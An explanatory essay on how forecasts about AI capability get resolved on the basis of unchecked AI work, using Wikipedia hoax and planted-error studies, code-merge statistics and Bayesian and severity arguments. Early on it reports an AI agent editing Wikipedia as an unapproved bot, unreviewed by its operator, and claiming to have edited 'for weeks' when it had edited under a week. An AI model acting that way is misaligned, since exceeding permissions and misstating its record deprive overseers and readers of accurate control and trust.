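# How to treat unchecked AI work when resolving forecasts about AI capability

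## How AI forecasts come to depend on work nobody checked

A forecast about AI capability is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, usually with a date and a probability. For some forecasts, people decide whether the prediction came true by looking at what others did with the AI's work, such as accepting its code into a software project, publishing its paper at a conference, or leaving its encyclopedia edit in place for three months. These records are easy to look up, but they look the same whether people read the work closely or never opened it. A forecast that relies on them may therefore be judged correct because of work that nobody checked.

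Wikipedia had an early case of this in the first week of March 2026, when an AI agent (a language model inside software that lets it act without a person approving each step) began editing under the account name TomWikiAssist. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the encyclopedia, the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude and worked on pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several new articles. TomWikiAssist (2026) named three of them in *The Interrogation*, a post on its blog: "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight".

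Volunteer patrollers look over every newly created Wikipedia article, and on March 6 they recognised TomWikiAssist's prose as a language model's. The agent confirmed it on its user page, and an administrator blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. These checks concerned writing style and bot approval, and the accuracy of the articles hardly came up. By the agent's own account, editors barely mentioned its edits, and its operator had not reviewed them before they went live. The Wikipedian came closest to assessing their quality when it called "Long Bets" a competent summary, good enough for a casual review though not for an expert one. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quoted a post in which the agent claimed to have made cited and accurate edits "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but by The Wikipedian's dates it had been editing for less than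 a week.

Patrollers check new Wikipedia articles, but edits to old pages don't get the same review, and whether anyone reads them carefully depends largely on who is watching the page. Editors had been arguing since mid-February about what protection they had against agents, in a thread that ran to more than 140 comments. One editor claimed that anyone in the thread could have an agent edit Wikipedia "undetected. That's the problem." Nobody tested this claim, and the known cases can't settle it because they include only agents that were detected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, uncovered attempted edits by OpenAI's agents only after it opened an investigation, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

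### Who decides whether a forecast came true

Suppose somebody had wanted to forecast, in February 2026, how good such an agent's edits would be. They would naturally have turned to a forecasting platform, where many people put probabilities on the same question. Metaculus, one of the best known, specifies its questions so that everyone understands beforehand which outcomes will count. The written rules for deciding this are the *resolution criteria*, and the person, panel or platform that applies them is the *resolver*. On Metaculus, only the platform's own administrators resolve questions. On Manifold, where people trade in play money, a question's creator normally resolves it, and others may step in if the creator has gone inactive.

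Resolvers do not have much time. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, writers should leave little room for discretion and use regularly published numerical data where they can. The platform rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. This is good policy for most subjects, but it nearly rules out checking the work when a question is about the quality of a large body of work. If a competent person needs five minutes to check one edit against its source, checking a thousand edits takes more than 80 hours, while a short script can count how many of them are still there.

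The same guidelines include forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitively whether the event happened. The test catches vague wording, but it lets through questions that have a definite answer no ordinary resolver can find out.

Metaculus' *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post* is a clear example. LessWrong is a discussion forum whose moderators "curate", or recommend to readers, a few posts. Forecasters have to estimate when the moderators will first curate a post that an AI wrote and that nobody has yet revealed to be AI-written. Someone who knew who wrote every post could resolve the question immediately, but the public by definition doesn't know when the event happens, so an administrator has to wait for the authorship to be revealed. If the author keeps quiet, the question stays open, just as it would if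 no AI had ever written a curated post.

Fourteen people had forecast on the question, with a median estimate of September 4, 2025. By June 2026 that date had passed and the question was still open. Taken at face value, the group thought it more likely than not that the event had already happened without anyone noticing. The median deserves little weight, though, because there were so few forecasters and some may never have come back to update. The moderators presumably read what they curate, so a post of this kind would have passed a real check of its quality, but nobody would have checked who wrote it.

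### Merged, published, not reverted

Most questions avoid that problem by settling for a visible outcome, which for code is the merge. A programmer or an agent proposes a change to a project as a *pull request*, and a maintainer either merges it into the shared code or closes it. This gives question writers the kind of number they want. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and closed 21.6%, with the rest still open.

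The speed of those decisions is less reassuring. The median for OpenAI's Codex was under an hour. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) looked only at changes meant to make software run faster, and found that agents' merged pull requests were accepted after a median of 0.03 hours (about two minutes), compared with 2.65 hours for human ones. Such a fast merge doesn't prove neglect, because a developer may have read the code inside the agent's own tool before opening the pull request, and automated tests may have run. The merge record doesn't show whether any of this checking happened.

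Most pull requests from AI agents now get some review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. But among projects that do merge without review, the no-review rate for agents' work was 25% for bug fixes and 69% for tests, which are meant to catch errors in other code. Maintainers seem to focus on the changes they consider riskiest. That is sensible, but it makes "merged" better evidence of careful review for some kinds of changes than for others.

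*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) also treats merge outcomes as a proxy for the quality of contributions, but acknowledges that a low merge rate may reflect a mismatch with what a project needs. Other researchers track how long merged code stays unmodified, but Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that the result for at least one agent depends on the choice of method.

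"Published" is a harder condition to meet than "merged", because referees normally read a paper first. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) uses journal rank to judge quality, requiring a journal in the top 50 of the Scimago rankings. Other questions depend on whether an AI is listed as an author. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025), a real-money contract, would have paid out if one of three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR) had published such a paper that year. Preprints did not count, and the answer was no. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* extends the deadline to the end of 2027, and in June 2026 its forecasters put the probability at 63%.

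Author lists are quick to check, but they miss every paper that an AI wrote and a human signed, and there may be many of those. When NeurIPS ran a detector over the 969 submissions to a 2026 track that required human writing, 273 got the highest possible score for AI-generated text. A forecasting question about listed authors therefore measures, in good part, how willing people are to credit an AI.

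On Wikipedia, an edit may be taken as checked because nobody has reverted it. Any editor can undo another's change, and the page history records it, but an edit can also survive because nobody examined it. The criteria for Manifold's *Will Wikipedia accept prediction markets as a source before 2030?* address this by requiring a general policy or norm and excluding a stray citation that stays up with "nobody caring enough to contest it". Traders still disagreed over a link to a market on Polymarket, another prediction platform, in Wikipedia's article about Polymarket. One argued that the link had been added that September and that about ten editors in good standing had since discussed the article, including the part containing the link, without objecting. Another replied that this vastly overestimated the scrutiny editors give to individual citations. Neither could show whether any of the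 ten had clicked on the link. The question's creator did not think the link was enough, since accepting a source has to mean more than citing it once.

Forecasting questions can test quality directly. Manifold's *Before 2027, will there be an AI-written competitor to Wikipedia* has criteria for how well the articles support their claims and uses a random sample. Manifold's *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing*, about imitating an economist who blogs, resolves yes only if someone runs a test and reports that the AI passed. Resolving such questions takes either that kind of effort or a good deal of discretion. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us* had to choose yes or no and chose yes, but conceded that one could make the case for either. A commenter on the same question asked whether it counted if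 they ended up rewriting most of the code.

### Four cases and two visible outcomes

A *contribution* is one unit of AI work, such as an edit, a code change or a paper, added to a shared body of work. It is *sound* if a competent reviewer who checked it fully would accept it as correct and fit for its purpose, whether or not anyone ever does check it. *Survival* means only that the contribution has not been removed or changed by a stated time.

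An agent might edit a page to say that a village railway station closed in 1964. A local historian who checks the date against the source will remove the edit only if it is wrong. If nobody checks, the edit stays whether or not it is right.

| | Someone able to judge it checked it | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Stands | Stands |
| Unsound | Gone | Stands |

The number of survivors is the sum of three of these four cells, and it doesn't show how many came from each. If 950 edits survive, all of them might come from the top left, or nearly all from the bottom right. The survivors in the right-hand column are *unchecked survivors*, contributions that still stand although, as far as anyone knows, nobody able to judge them has examined them.

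The table makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. Real reviewers miss errors, and they also remove good work for reasons unrelated to error. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against text from language models in new and existing articles, with an exception for suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. An editor can therefore delete an agent's accurate paragraph because an agent wrote it. Mistakes and rules of this kind make survival a weaker sign of quality in the left-hand column, while work in the right-hand column survives at the same rate whether it is good or bad.

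### A thousand edits

Suppose someone forecasts that at least 90% of an AI agent's edits to an online encyclopedia will be sound. The agent makes 1,000 edits, 200 to busy pages and 800 to quiet ones that few people read. The resolver does not have the 80 hours needed to check them all, so they instead count the edits still in place after 90 days.

| | Edits made | Still standing after 90 days | Removed or changed | Survival |
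|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy pages | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Quiet pages | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| All pages | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The resolver is about to answer yes, for two plausible reasons. The survival rate of edits is five points above the threshold. Edits also survive no more often on quiet pages than on busy ones, so bad edits don't seem to have been accumulating on pages that few people visit.

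But the forecast was about whether the edits were sound, and the table only shows whether they survived. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks moderators to confirm that a question's headline makes no stronger or weaker claim than its criteria. A question would fail that check if its headline were about sound edits but its criteria counted surviving ones. The share of edits that survive can be very different from the share that are sound. An agent that makes errors in one of every twenty edits will lose 5% of its edits if readers catch every error. An agent that makes errors in half its edits will also lose 5% if readers catch only one error in ten.

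A less extreme case would also change the answer. Suppose editors were right about all 50 of the edits they undid. The answer is still yes if up to 50 of the 950 remaining edits are unsound, but 51 would make it no. If all 51 were on quiet pages, they would be about one in fifteen of the remaining edits there.

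## Deciding what the forecast claims and what survival can prove

The person who resolved the forecast about the thousand edits measured whether the edits survived, but the forecast was about whether they were sound. A looser forecast, such as "the agent will edit the encyclopedia well", can mean at least four things. The question writer has to pick one, because the survival of an unchecked edit can settle some of them but is almost no evidence for others.

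| What the forecast claims | Example | What an unchecked survivor shows |
|---|---|---|
| The work is sound | At least 90% of the edits will be correct and fit for purpose | Almost nothing, if unsound edits usually stay up too |
| A named process accepts it | The project will merge the agent's code | Acceptance, but only if the process treats silence as consent |
| It passes unnoticed | No editor will challenge the edit within 90 days | That the claim is true of this edit |
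| The AI succeeds reliably | The agent will get 19 of every 20 edits right | That the agent made an attempt |

Even careful reviewers may accept unsound code or reject sound code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 47 patches (small code changes) that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they approved only about 68% of the 47. Some of the disagreement was probably about taste, since they rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. They also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. Still, a merge seems to record one maintainer's decision on one day. It can resolve a forecast about whether the project will merge the code,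 but it is too little evidence to resolve one about whether the code is good.

When AI work survives unchecked, its survival alone can prove only that it passed unnoticed. An edit that is still up and unchallenged after 90 days has passed unnoticed for 90 days, even if nobody read it. The Metaculus question about an AI-written LessWrong post involves this kind of claim, that the post's AI authorship goes unnoticed.

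A forecast's writer may mean that readers couldn't tell the difference even if they tried, which is a harder standard. Manifold's question about imitating Robin Hanson includes a test of this. Readers see pairs of posts, know that an AI wrote one post in each pair, and have to pick the real Hanson. The AI passes if at least 60% of readers fail to tell the two apart in at least 30% of the pairs. An edit that nobody opened hasn't passed a test like this.

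Showing that the agent is reliable requires a success rate, which means counting its attempts as well as its successes. Unless the agent is nearly always wrong, some of its 950 surviving edits must be sound. They therefore support the claim that it can sometimes produce a sound edit, but they don't show how often it does.

### How much survival adds

Most people care about whether an agent's edits are sound, and an example shows how strongly survival supports that claim. Suppose 700 of 1,000 edits are sound, and nobody removes a sound one. If readers remove five of every six unsound edits, 250 of the 300 go and 50 stay. Of the 750 surviving edits, 700 are sound, so a surviving edit has a 93% chance of being sound.

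If readers catch only one unsound edit in six, 250 unsound edits stay up alongside the 700 sound ones. The chance that a surviving edit is sound is then 700 out of 950, or 74%. It was 70% before anyone knew which edits had survived, so surviving three months raises it by less than four points.

The general version needs three quantities. Let *q* be the share of edits that are sound to begin with. Let *d* be the *detection probability*, the chance that somebody finds and removes an unsound edit within the period. Let *f* be the chance that somebody removes a sound one. The edits that are both sound and still standing make up a share *q*(1 − *f*) of the total, and those that are unsound and still standing make up (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives

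P(sound | survives) = *q*(1 − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)]

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence. Equivalently, survival multiplies the odds of soundness by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). If *f* is zero, that multiplier is 6 when *d* is 5/6 but only 1.2 when *d* is 1/6.

When *d* equals *f*, the multiplier is one and survival is no evidence that the work is right. This happens on a page that nobody reads, where both chances are zero. It can also happen on a page that gets plenty of attention, if patrollers delete an agent's work because an agent did it, without checking whether it is right.

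Survival can even be evidence that an edit is unsound. Suppose volunteers delete long AI-written additions on sight but overlook small changes to dates, and the small changes are wrong more often. If, as a result, sound edits have a 20% chance of removal and unsound ones 10%, the share of edits that are sound falls from 70% at the start to 67% among the survivors.

### From one edit to the whole batch

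The formula takes *q* as given, but *q* is what the forecast about the thousand edits predicts. The resolver has to work backwards from the survival rate, which requires a value for *d*. If nobody removes sound edits, the unsound share is the removed share divided by *d*. In the example, editors removed 5% of the edits, which implies that 6% were unsound if *d* is 5/6 and 30% if *d* is 1/6. The forecast that at least 90% would be sound comes true only if readers catch at least half of the unsound edits.

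The resolver was also reassured that edits survived equally often on busy and quiet pages. This is much less comforting if readers of quiet pages catch fewer errors:

| | Edits made | Removed or changed | Assumed *d* | Unsound edits implied | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy pages | 200 | 10 | 5/6 | 12 | 94% |
| Quiet pages | 800 | 40 | 1/6 | 240 | 70% |
| All pages | 1,000 | 50 | | 252 | 75% |

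With these detection probabilities, equal survival means the agent was wrong five times as often on the quiet pages, and the forecast fails by a wide margin. The two fractions are only illustrations, and real ones have to come from measurements, such as research on how long vandalism lasts on Wikipedia.

Harmless changes complicate the calculation further, especially for code. Rahman and colleagues found that 18.8% of the content modifications they studied altered only whitespace. Tracking lines by number recorded about twice as many modifications as tracking the lines themselves, because adding a line shifts every line below it. Such changes lower the survival rate even when nobody has found a fault, so a resolver who divided the modified share by *d* would count errors the agent never made.

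### Tests that the work could have failed

In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis H. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it "would not have passed the test so well, were H false". *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method had little or no ability to find flaws.

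One of Mayo's examples is a model that researchers at Duke University used in clinical trials to choose chemotherapy for cancer patients. Researchers normally check such a model by holding back some of the data and seeing whether the model predicts it. A student reported that the developers had dropped more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. A model checked this way could hardly fail. When researchers elsewhere applied the same methods but kept the held-back data separate from the rest, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

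Survival easily meets Mayo's first condition, since a sound edit would be expected to stay up, but it has trouble with the second. A single unsound edit fails the test with probability *d*. The resolver set the pass mark for the batch at 90% survival. If readers catch one unsound edit in six, survival drops below 90% only when more than 60% of the edits are unsound. So the 950 survivors are poor evidence that 90% of the edits are sound, though they would be decent evidence that most are.

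A test's severity also depends on the kind of error it is looking for. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that nobody can judge how stringent a test is without naming the alternatives. Take the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is enough to favour it over "all swans are black", but hardly helps to separate it from "fewer than 80% are white". Mayo replies that ruling out one convenient alternative proves little, because all the other percentages remain possible. On either view, if an edit survives three months on a busy page, that may be a severe test of whether it is obscene vandalism but scarcely a test of whether a village station closed in 1964, as the edit claims.

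The best-known criticism of severity is that it ignores base rates, meaning how common something is. The philosopher Colin Howson made this criticism in 1997, and Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that errs 5% of the time in each direction. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the claim that they are ill seems to have passed a severe test, because a healthy person would probably have tested negative. Yet the chance that they have the disease is only about 2%, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. Howson concluded that passing a severe test does not by itself indicate that a claim is correct.

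Mayo answers that significance tests were never meant for items drawn at random from a population with a known rate, where Bayes' theorem is the right tool. Mayo (2018), in *Power and Severity*, finds a formula of the same form as the one above useful for airport luggage, where dangerous bags have a real frequency. The formula doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a scientific hypothesis, because nobody can list the population that the hypothesis came from. Dethier thinks this answer defeats Howson's argument. Other critics reply that people still want to know how probable a claim is, and Dethier finds that they haven't shown why this should matter more than how well the claim was tested. But he doubts that Mayo's arguments would persuade a committed Bayesian.

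A resolver can use both ideas. The formula applies directly to a single edit from a batch with a known error rate, just as it does to a suitcase. But the forecast is about the error rate itself. A resolver who bases *q* on their general opinion of the agent will get roughly the same number out whenever *d* is low. With *q* at 95% and *d* and *f* at zero, every survivor is 95% likely to be sound even though nobody has checked anything. Two resolvers with different opinions of AI would answer the same question differently from the same record, which resolution criteria are supposed to prevent.

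### "Nobody checks human work either"

People who want to count surviving AI work as successful can fairly point out that most human work is checked no more carefully. Human edits to rarely visited pages also go unread, and maintainers merge some human code without review. When METR's maintainers re-reviewed human patches that their projects had merged, they rejected nearly a third. If people trust human contributors with this record, it seems inconsistent to demand more of an AI.

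But we could be just as consistent by trusting the human record less. The fact that human edits also go unread doesn't make an unread AI edit more likely to be right. If the forecast is that 90% of the AI's edits will be sound, human error rates are irrelevant.

Human edits do matter when the forecast is explicitly about parity with humans, and this is where the argument is strongest. If the claim is that AI edits will survive as often as human ones, survival rates settle it, regardless of how many edits anyone checked. But comparing survival can test whether AI edits are *as sound as* human ones only where both face the same *d* and *f*. Suppose both survive at 95%, but the AI works mostly on quiet pages and the humans on busy ones. With the detection probabilities in the table, 30% of the AI's edits are unsound, compared with 6% of the humans'.

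It helps to compare AI and human work from the same places, as *Will It Survive?* (2026) did for code in 215 open-source repositories. The study found a hazard ratio of 0.83 when each pull request counted equally, which means that at any given moment a line from an agent was about 17% less likely to be modified than a human one. That is a good result for the agents if the question is about survival, but the reason may be either that their code had fewer faults or that fewer people were using it closely enough to find them.

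Rahman and colleagues ran 88 comparisons of how long agent and human code lasted, 44 of them on agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. In 24 of those 44, agent code lasted longer than human code, and in only one did it change sooner. The results for Devin, an agent that works on its own, depended far more on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. That fell to three once the analysis allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, and no comparison within repositories found a difference. A question about whether agent code survives as long as human code therefore has to fix the unit, the period and the comparison group in advance, so that the resolver can't determine the answer through the choice of method.

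The most direct way to test whether AI work is as sound as human work is to have the same reviewers judge both without knowing which is which. METR's maintainers also reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Even after adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human patches, roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed automated tests would not have been merged. The agents ran on models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do. But it does show that blind review can reveal many problems that automated tests miss.

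### "Somebody would have complained"

If an agent's bad edits draw more complaints than its good ones, a lack of complaints raises the chance that the work is sound, and a sceptic can't treat it as a sign of well-hidden errors. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses the same reasoning to reject a claim by the California politician Earl Warren, who told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of all. The essay argues that evidence should favour whichever hypothesis made it more likely, and a lack of sabotage is more likely when there are no saboteurs.

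How much it raises the chance varies. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sandy Goldberg considers the thought "I would have heard about it by now." This reasoning works well for a sports fan wondering whether the team has traded its star player. But a friend of Goldberg's used it to deny that extreme poverty had fallen significantly over two decades, when in fact it had fallen and the news had drawn relatively little coverage.

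An error in an encyclopedia is usually more like the poverty figures than the trade. It draws a complaint only if someone reads the passage, knows enough to see the mistake and takes the trouble to report it. If each of these happens half the time, only one error in eight leads to a complaint. For a passage with a 70% chance of being sound, the absence of complaints then raises that chance to 73%.

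A lack of complaints is much stronger evidence that work is correct when errors would be easy to notice. If an agent's change had broken a shop's payment page, customers would have complained within hours, so a week without complaints is strong evidence that payments work, but hardly any evidence that the page is secure. Anyone who relies on a lack of complaints should be able to say who would have noticed that kind of error and how they would have reported it.

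### "Demanding proof is unfair to AI"

The last defence is that a rule that counts only checked work leaves out real successes, because agents do much of their work where few people look. Someone who expects AI to fail could also use the demand for proof to avoid ever changing their mind.

One of Mayo's examples shows why this worry is reasonable. Isaac comes from a town where only one resident in a thousand is ready for college, and he passes a readiness test. In Dethier's version, the test errs 5% of the time in each direction. If an admissions officer starts from the town's base rate, Isaac's chance of being ready is still only about 2%, so he had little reason to take the test. A resolver who sets *q* very low because older models made many mistakes could treat a new model the same way, and then no ordinary result would be good enough.

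But Isaac has a grievance because he passed a good test. Unchecked edits haven't been tested that way, and the fair response is to check a random sample of them. Declining to count an edit as a success doesn't mean counting it as an error, because its quality is unknown until someone checks it.

When evidence is missing, a demand for proof unfairly favours whichever answer is the default. If a question resolves yes only on proof that at least 90% of an agent's edits are sound, missing evidence produces a no, and the agent gets no credit for success that nobody documented. If the question instead asks whether more than 10% of the edits will prove to be unsound, missing evidence still produces a no, but that answer makes the agent look good. Stating the default in advance at least lets forecasters allow for undocumented successes.

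## What Wikipedia vandalism and hoaxes show about undetected errors

Wikipedia is a good source of realistic values for *d*, the chance that somebody finds and removes an unsound edit, because it stores past versions of its pages and researchers have studied since the early 2000s how its volunteers repair damage. The share of errors that volunteers caught ranges from all to none across these studies, partly because of the kinds of errors the researchers looked at and how they found those errors.

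Editors repair crude damage to Wikipedia fastest. In *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004) charted the histories of Wikipedia pages and found that when someone deleted nearly all of a page's text, editors usually restored it within minutes. But people can see that something is wrong with a blank page without knowing anything about the subject.

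### How quickly editors catch hoaxes

Hoaxes are closer to the AI case because their creators want them to look like real articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about people, events and things that had never existed. In each case, a user created the article, a patroller reviewed it, somebody flagged it as a hoax, and editors deleted it. Patrollers review 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

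The researchers timed each hoax from patrol to flagging. Editors flagged 90% within an hour, in practice during the patrol itself. After that, flagging slowed greatly. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the rounded shares in the middle column.

| Time since patrol | Hoaxes flagged so far | Daily chance that someone flags a hoax still standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 92% | 92% in the first day |
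| 1 week | 94% | about 5% |
| 1 month | 96% | about 2% |
| 1 year | 99% | under 0.5% |

A hoax that had lasted one day had an even chance of lasting another month, and an 18% chance of lasting another year. This is probably because clumsy hoaxes are caught first, leaving those that are harder to recognise, and because articles get less scrutiny over time. A patroller looks at a new article once, and after that detection depends on whoever happens to read it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their records whether a hoax survived because it was skilful or because a careless patroller let it through and few people saw it afterwards.

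A resolver who counts survivors after 90 days is therefore mostly measuring what happened on the first day. Waiting longer helps with the harder cases, since about three-quarters of the hoaxes that outlasted the first month were flagged by the end of the year, but forecasters usually want an answer sooner than that.

Patrollers also missed hoaxes that they had looked at. Kumar and colleagues count 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers flagged and 2,692 that they let through, or about one in six. One hoax, about a "Bicholim conflict" that never took place, was listed as a "good article" for about five years. Editors award that status after a review, so at least one person had assessed and approved the article.

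Ordinary readers did not reliably catch hoaxes either. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median had three views a day, only slightly fewer than genuine articles of the same age. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Long-lived hoaxes collected more views in total before someone caught them. If every reader had the same small chance of spotting a hoax, popular and obscure hoaxes would have collected about the same number. There were 375 hoaxes with over 1,000 views each, and 24 with over 10,000.

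Server logs covering 213 of the hoaxes also show an average of 1.1 sources of incoming traffic per hoax, such as a search engine or another web page, and 7% had five or more. Most hoaxes therefore did little harm, but at least some of the exceptions were on pages that people visited.

### The hoaxes missing from the data

All 21,218 hoaxes are in the data because somebody caught them. The 99% in the table is the share of *caught* hoaxes that editors flagged within a year, and it leaves out any hoax that is still standing. To get the detection probability for all hoaxes, one has to multiply by *c*, the share that anyone ever catches:

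*d* (within a year) = 0.99 × *c*

*d* is 94% if editors eventually catch 95% of hoaxes, and about 50% if they catch half. The deletion records would show the same 99% in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which is right. A study of how quickly editors revert bad edits has the same problem if it finds those edits by looking for reverts. It can measure how fast successful repairs were, but it overstates the chance that a bad edit is repaired.

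Some hoaxes do escape detection. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on known hoaxes and ran it over Wikipedia's whole revision history. It found an article on Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur, that had been up for six years and 11 months. Another, on an invented children's author named Maurice Foxell, had lasted a year and seven months. Editors deleted both articles after the researchers flagged them. Nobody knows how many hoaxes the classifier missed.

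Small errors probably go unrecorded more often than whole hoax articles. The researchers studied complete hoax articles because Wikipedia has no tag for a single false fact in a mostly correct article. Such facts also don't go through the patrol that every new article gets. A 2013 op-ed in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, warned that false information "can and indeed does slide right through" on pages that no experienced editor is watching.

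One way around the problem is to get the list of errors from outside Wikipedia. When a journal retracts a paper, researchers can look up which Wikipedia pages cite it and time how long the citation stays uncorrected. The median was nearly four years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Editors corrected citations in the physical sciences fastest, with a median of 228 days. These errors are unusually hard to notice, because the citation may have been good when somebody added it and nothing on the page changes when the journal retracts the paper. Still, they lasted far longer than the hoaxes, nine in ten of which editors flagged within an hour.

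Another approach is to search for errors that everyone has missed. The Signpost (2025) published a test by an editor with over 50,000 edits, who had ChatGPT look for errors in 31 "featured" articles, which Wikipedia counts among its best. In 28 of them, ChatGPT found at least one error that the editor agreed was real. These articles had been reviewed far more than most, and errors had still survived. An article with an error can still be good, since a long article can contain one mistake and hundreds of correct statements.

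### Errors planted on purpose

The most direct way to measure *d* is to insert false statements and count how many disappear. The experimenter knows about every inserted error, so the data include the ones that nobody catches.

In 2004 the academic Alex Halavais added 13 false claims to various Wikipedia articles from a single pseudonymous account. He expected most of them to survive, according to the announcement quoted by CommerceNet, but editors removed all 13 within three hours. This became a standard example of how well Wikipedia corrects itself, but the philosopher P. D. Magnus explains in *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009) that somebody noticed the account was making bad changes and undid them all. He calls this an *association effect*. Because the 13 removals weren't independent, they are little better evidence of how well Wikipedia catches errors than one removal would be.

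A similar experiment at about the same time got the opposite result. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative?*, the blogger Frozen North reported inserting five errors over five days, all of which stayed until the blogger removed them. Five is a very small sample, though. Editors with a 45% chance of catching each error would still miss all five about one time in 20.

Magnus ran a better-designed test in November and December 2007. He added short fibs to biographies of philosophers, tried to keep patrollers who found one from being led to the others, and deleted any that remained after 48 hours. His log, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, lists 36 fibs. Editors reverted 15, flagged three as doubtful and left 18 alone. Some of the reverts were still not independent. For example, one patroller removed fibs about Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas within about a minute of each other. After adjusting for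 such cases, Magnus counted 10 out of 28, or 36%, as corrected or flagged.

With only 28 fibs, the standard 95% interval is wide, from about 21% to 54%, and it accounts only for sampling error. Biographies of famous philosophers may also get more or less attention than the pages an AI agent edits.

The timing in the log resembles that of the hoaxes. Editors dealt with 16 of the 36 fibs within nine hours, but only two of the other 20 in the remaining 39 hours. In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, Anderson (2008) notes that editors took about twice as long to correct the lower-profile articles, and that people on "vandal patrol" fixed 20–25% of the fibs. These patrollers watch recent changes, so they are unlikely to see an edit once it is no longer recent.

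The log partly supports the expectation that absurd fibs get removed and plausible ones stay. Editors removed a claim that Hegel ran naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin, and left one that Kant's friends admired his poetry and passed it around in manuscript. But they also removed a fairly dull sentence about Alan Turing's gout in under an hour and a half, and left Karl Popper's supposed remark about philosophy and milking cows.

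Chance evidently also affects whether an error is caught. A fib about David Hume wrestling in Bristol had been on Wikipedia for more than 48 hours when a vandal filled part of the same page with sexually explicit nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism immediately, and two minutes later marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation. The editor questioned the claim only because the much cruder edit had brought them to the page.

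In 2023, Magnus repeated the experiment and described the results as surprisingly similar (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*). Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* reports that editors removed more than a third of the errors within 48 hours both times. The two samples are too small to rule out a moderate change, but they show no sign that 15 years of new tools had greatly changed the odds that editors would remove an error quickly.

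Longer experiments suggest that many of the remaining errors would have stayed for some time. Gregory Kohs put false information into 30 articles and found that 63% of it lasted for weeks or months, according to the summary reproduced in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015). Magnus also quotes the journalist Dan Tynan, who added a false claim to a technology executive's biography. The claim stayed up for three months, through nearly 200 later edits, before anyone removed it. The people who made those edits evidently did not check it.

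These experiments use up volunteers' time and mislead readers. In Magnus's log, one patroller undid a series of the experiment's fibs and sent increasingly stern warnings to the address they came from. Magnus waited an hour and a half, then inserted another fib into the same article to see how diligent the patroller was. The patroller removed that too and sent a "final warning".

Magnus limited the harm by writing about dead philosophers and removing any remaining fibs after two days, but removing them so soon also limited what he could learn. Half the fibs were still up when he removed them, so we know only that they lasted at least 48 hours. Statisticians call it *censoring* when observation ends before the event of interest has happened. Kohs learned more about how long false statements last by leaving his up for longer, but this did more harm to readers. Someone resolving a forecast doesn't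 need to plant errors, because any errors in an agent's edits are already on the site, and a careful check of some of the edits can find them.

### When the bots stop working

Bots automatically revert a large share of Wikipedia's vandalism. An outage reduces checking without changing what vandals do, so it provides a natural experiment. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied several periods when a leading anti-vandalism bot was offline. As Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) summarize the study in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, damaging edits stayed up far longer during these periods. Human editors did eventually get to the damage.

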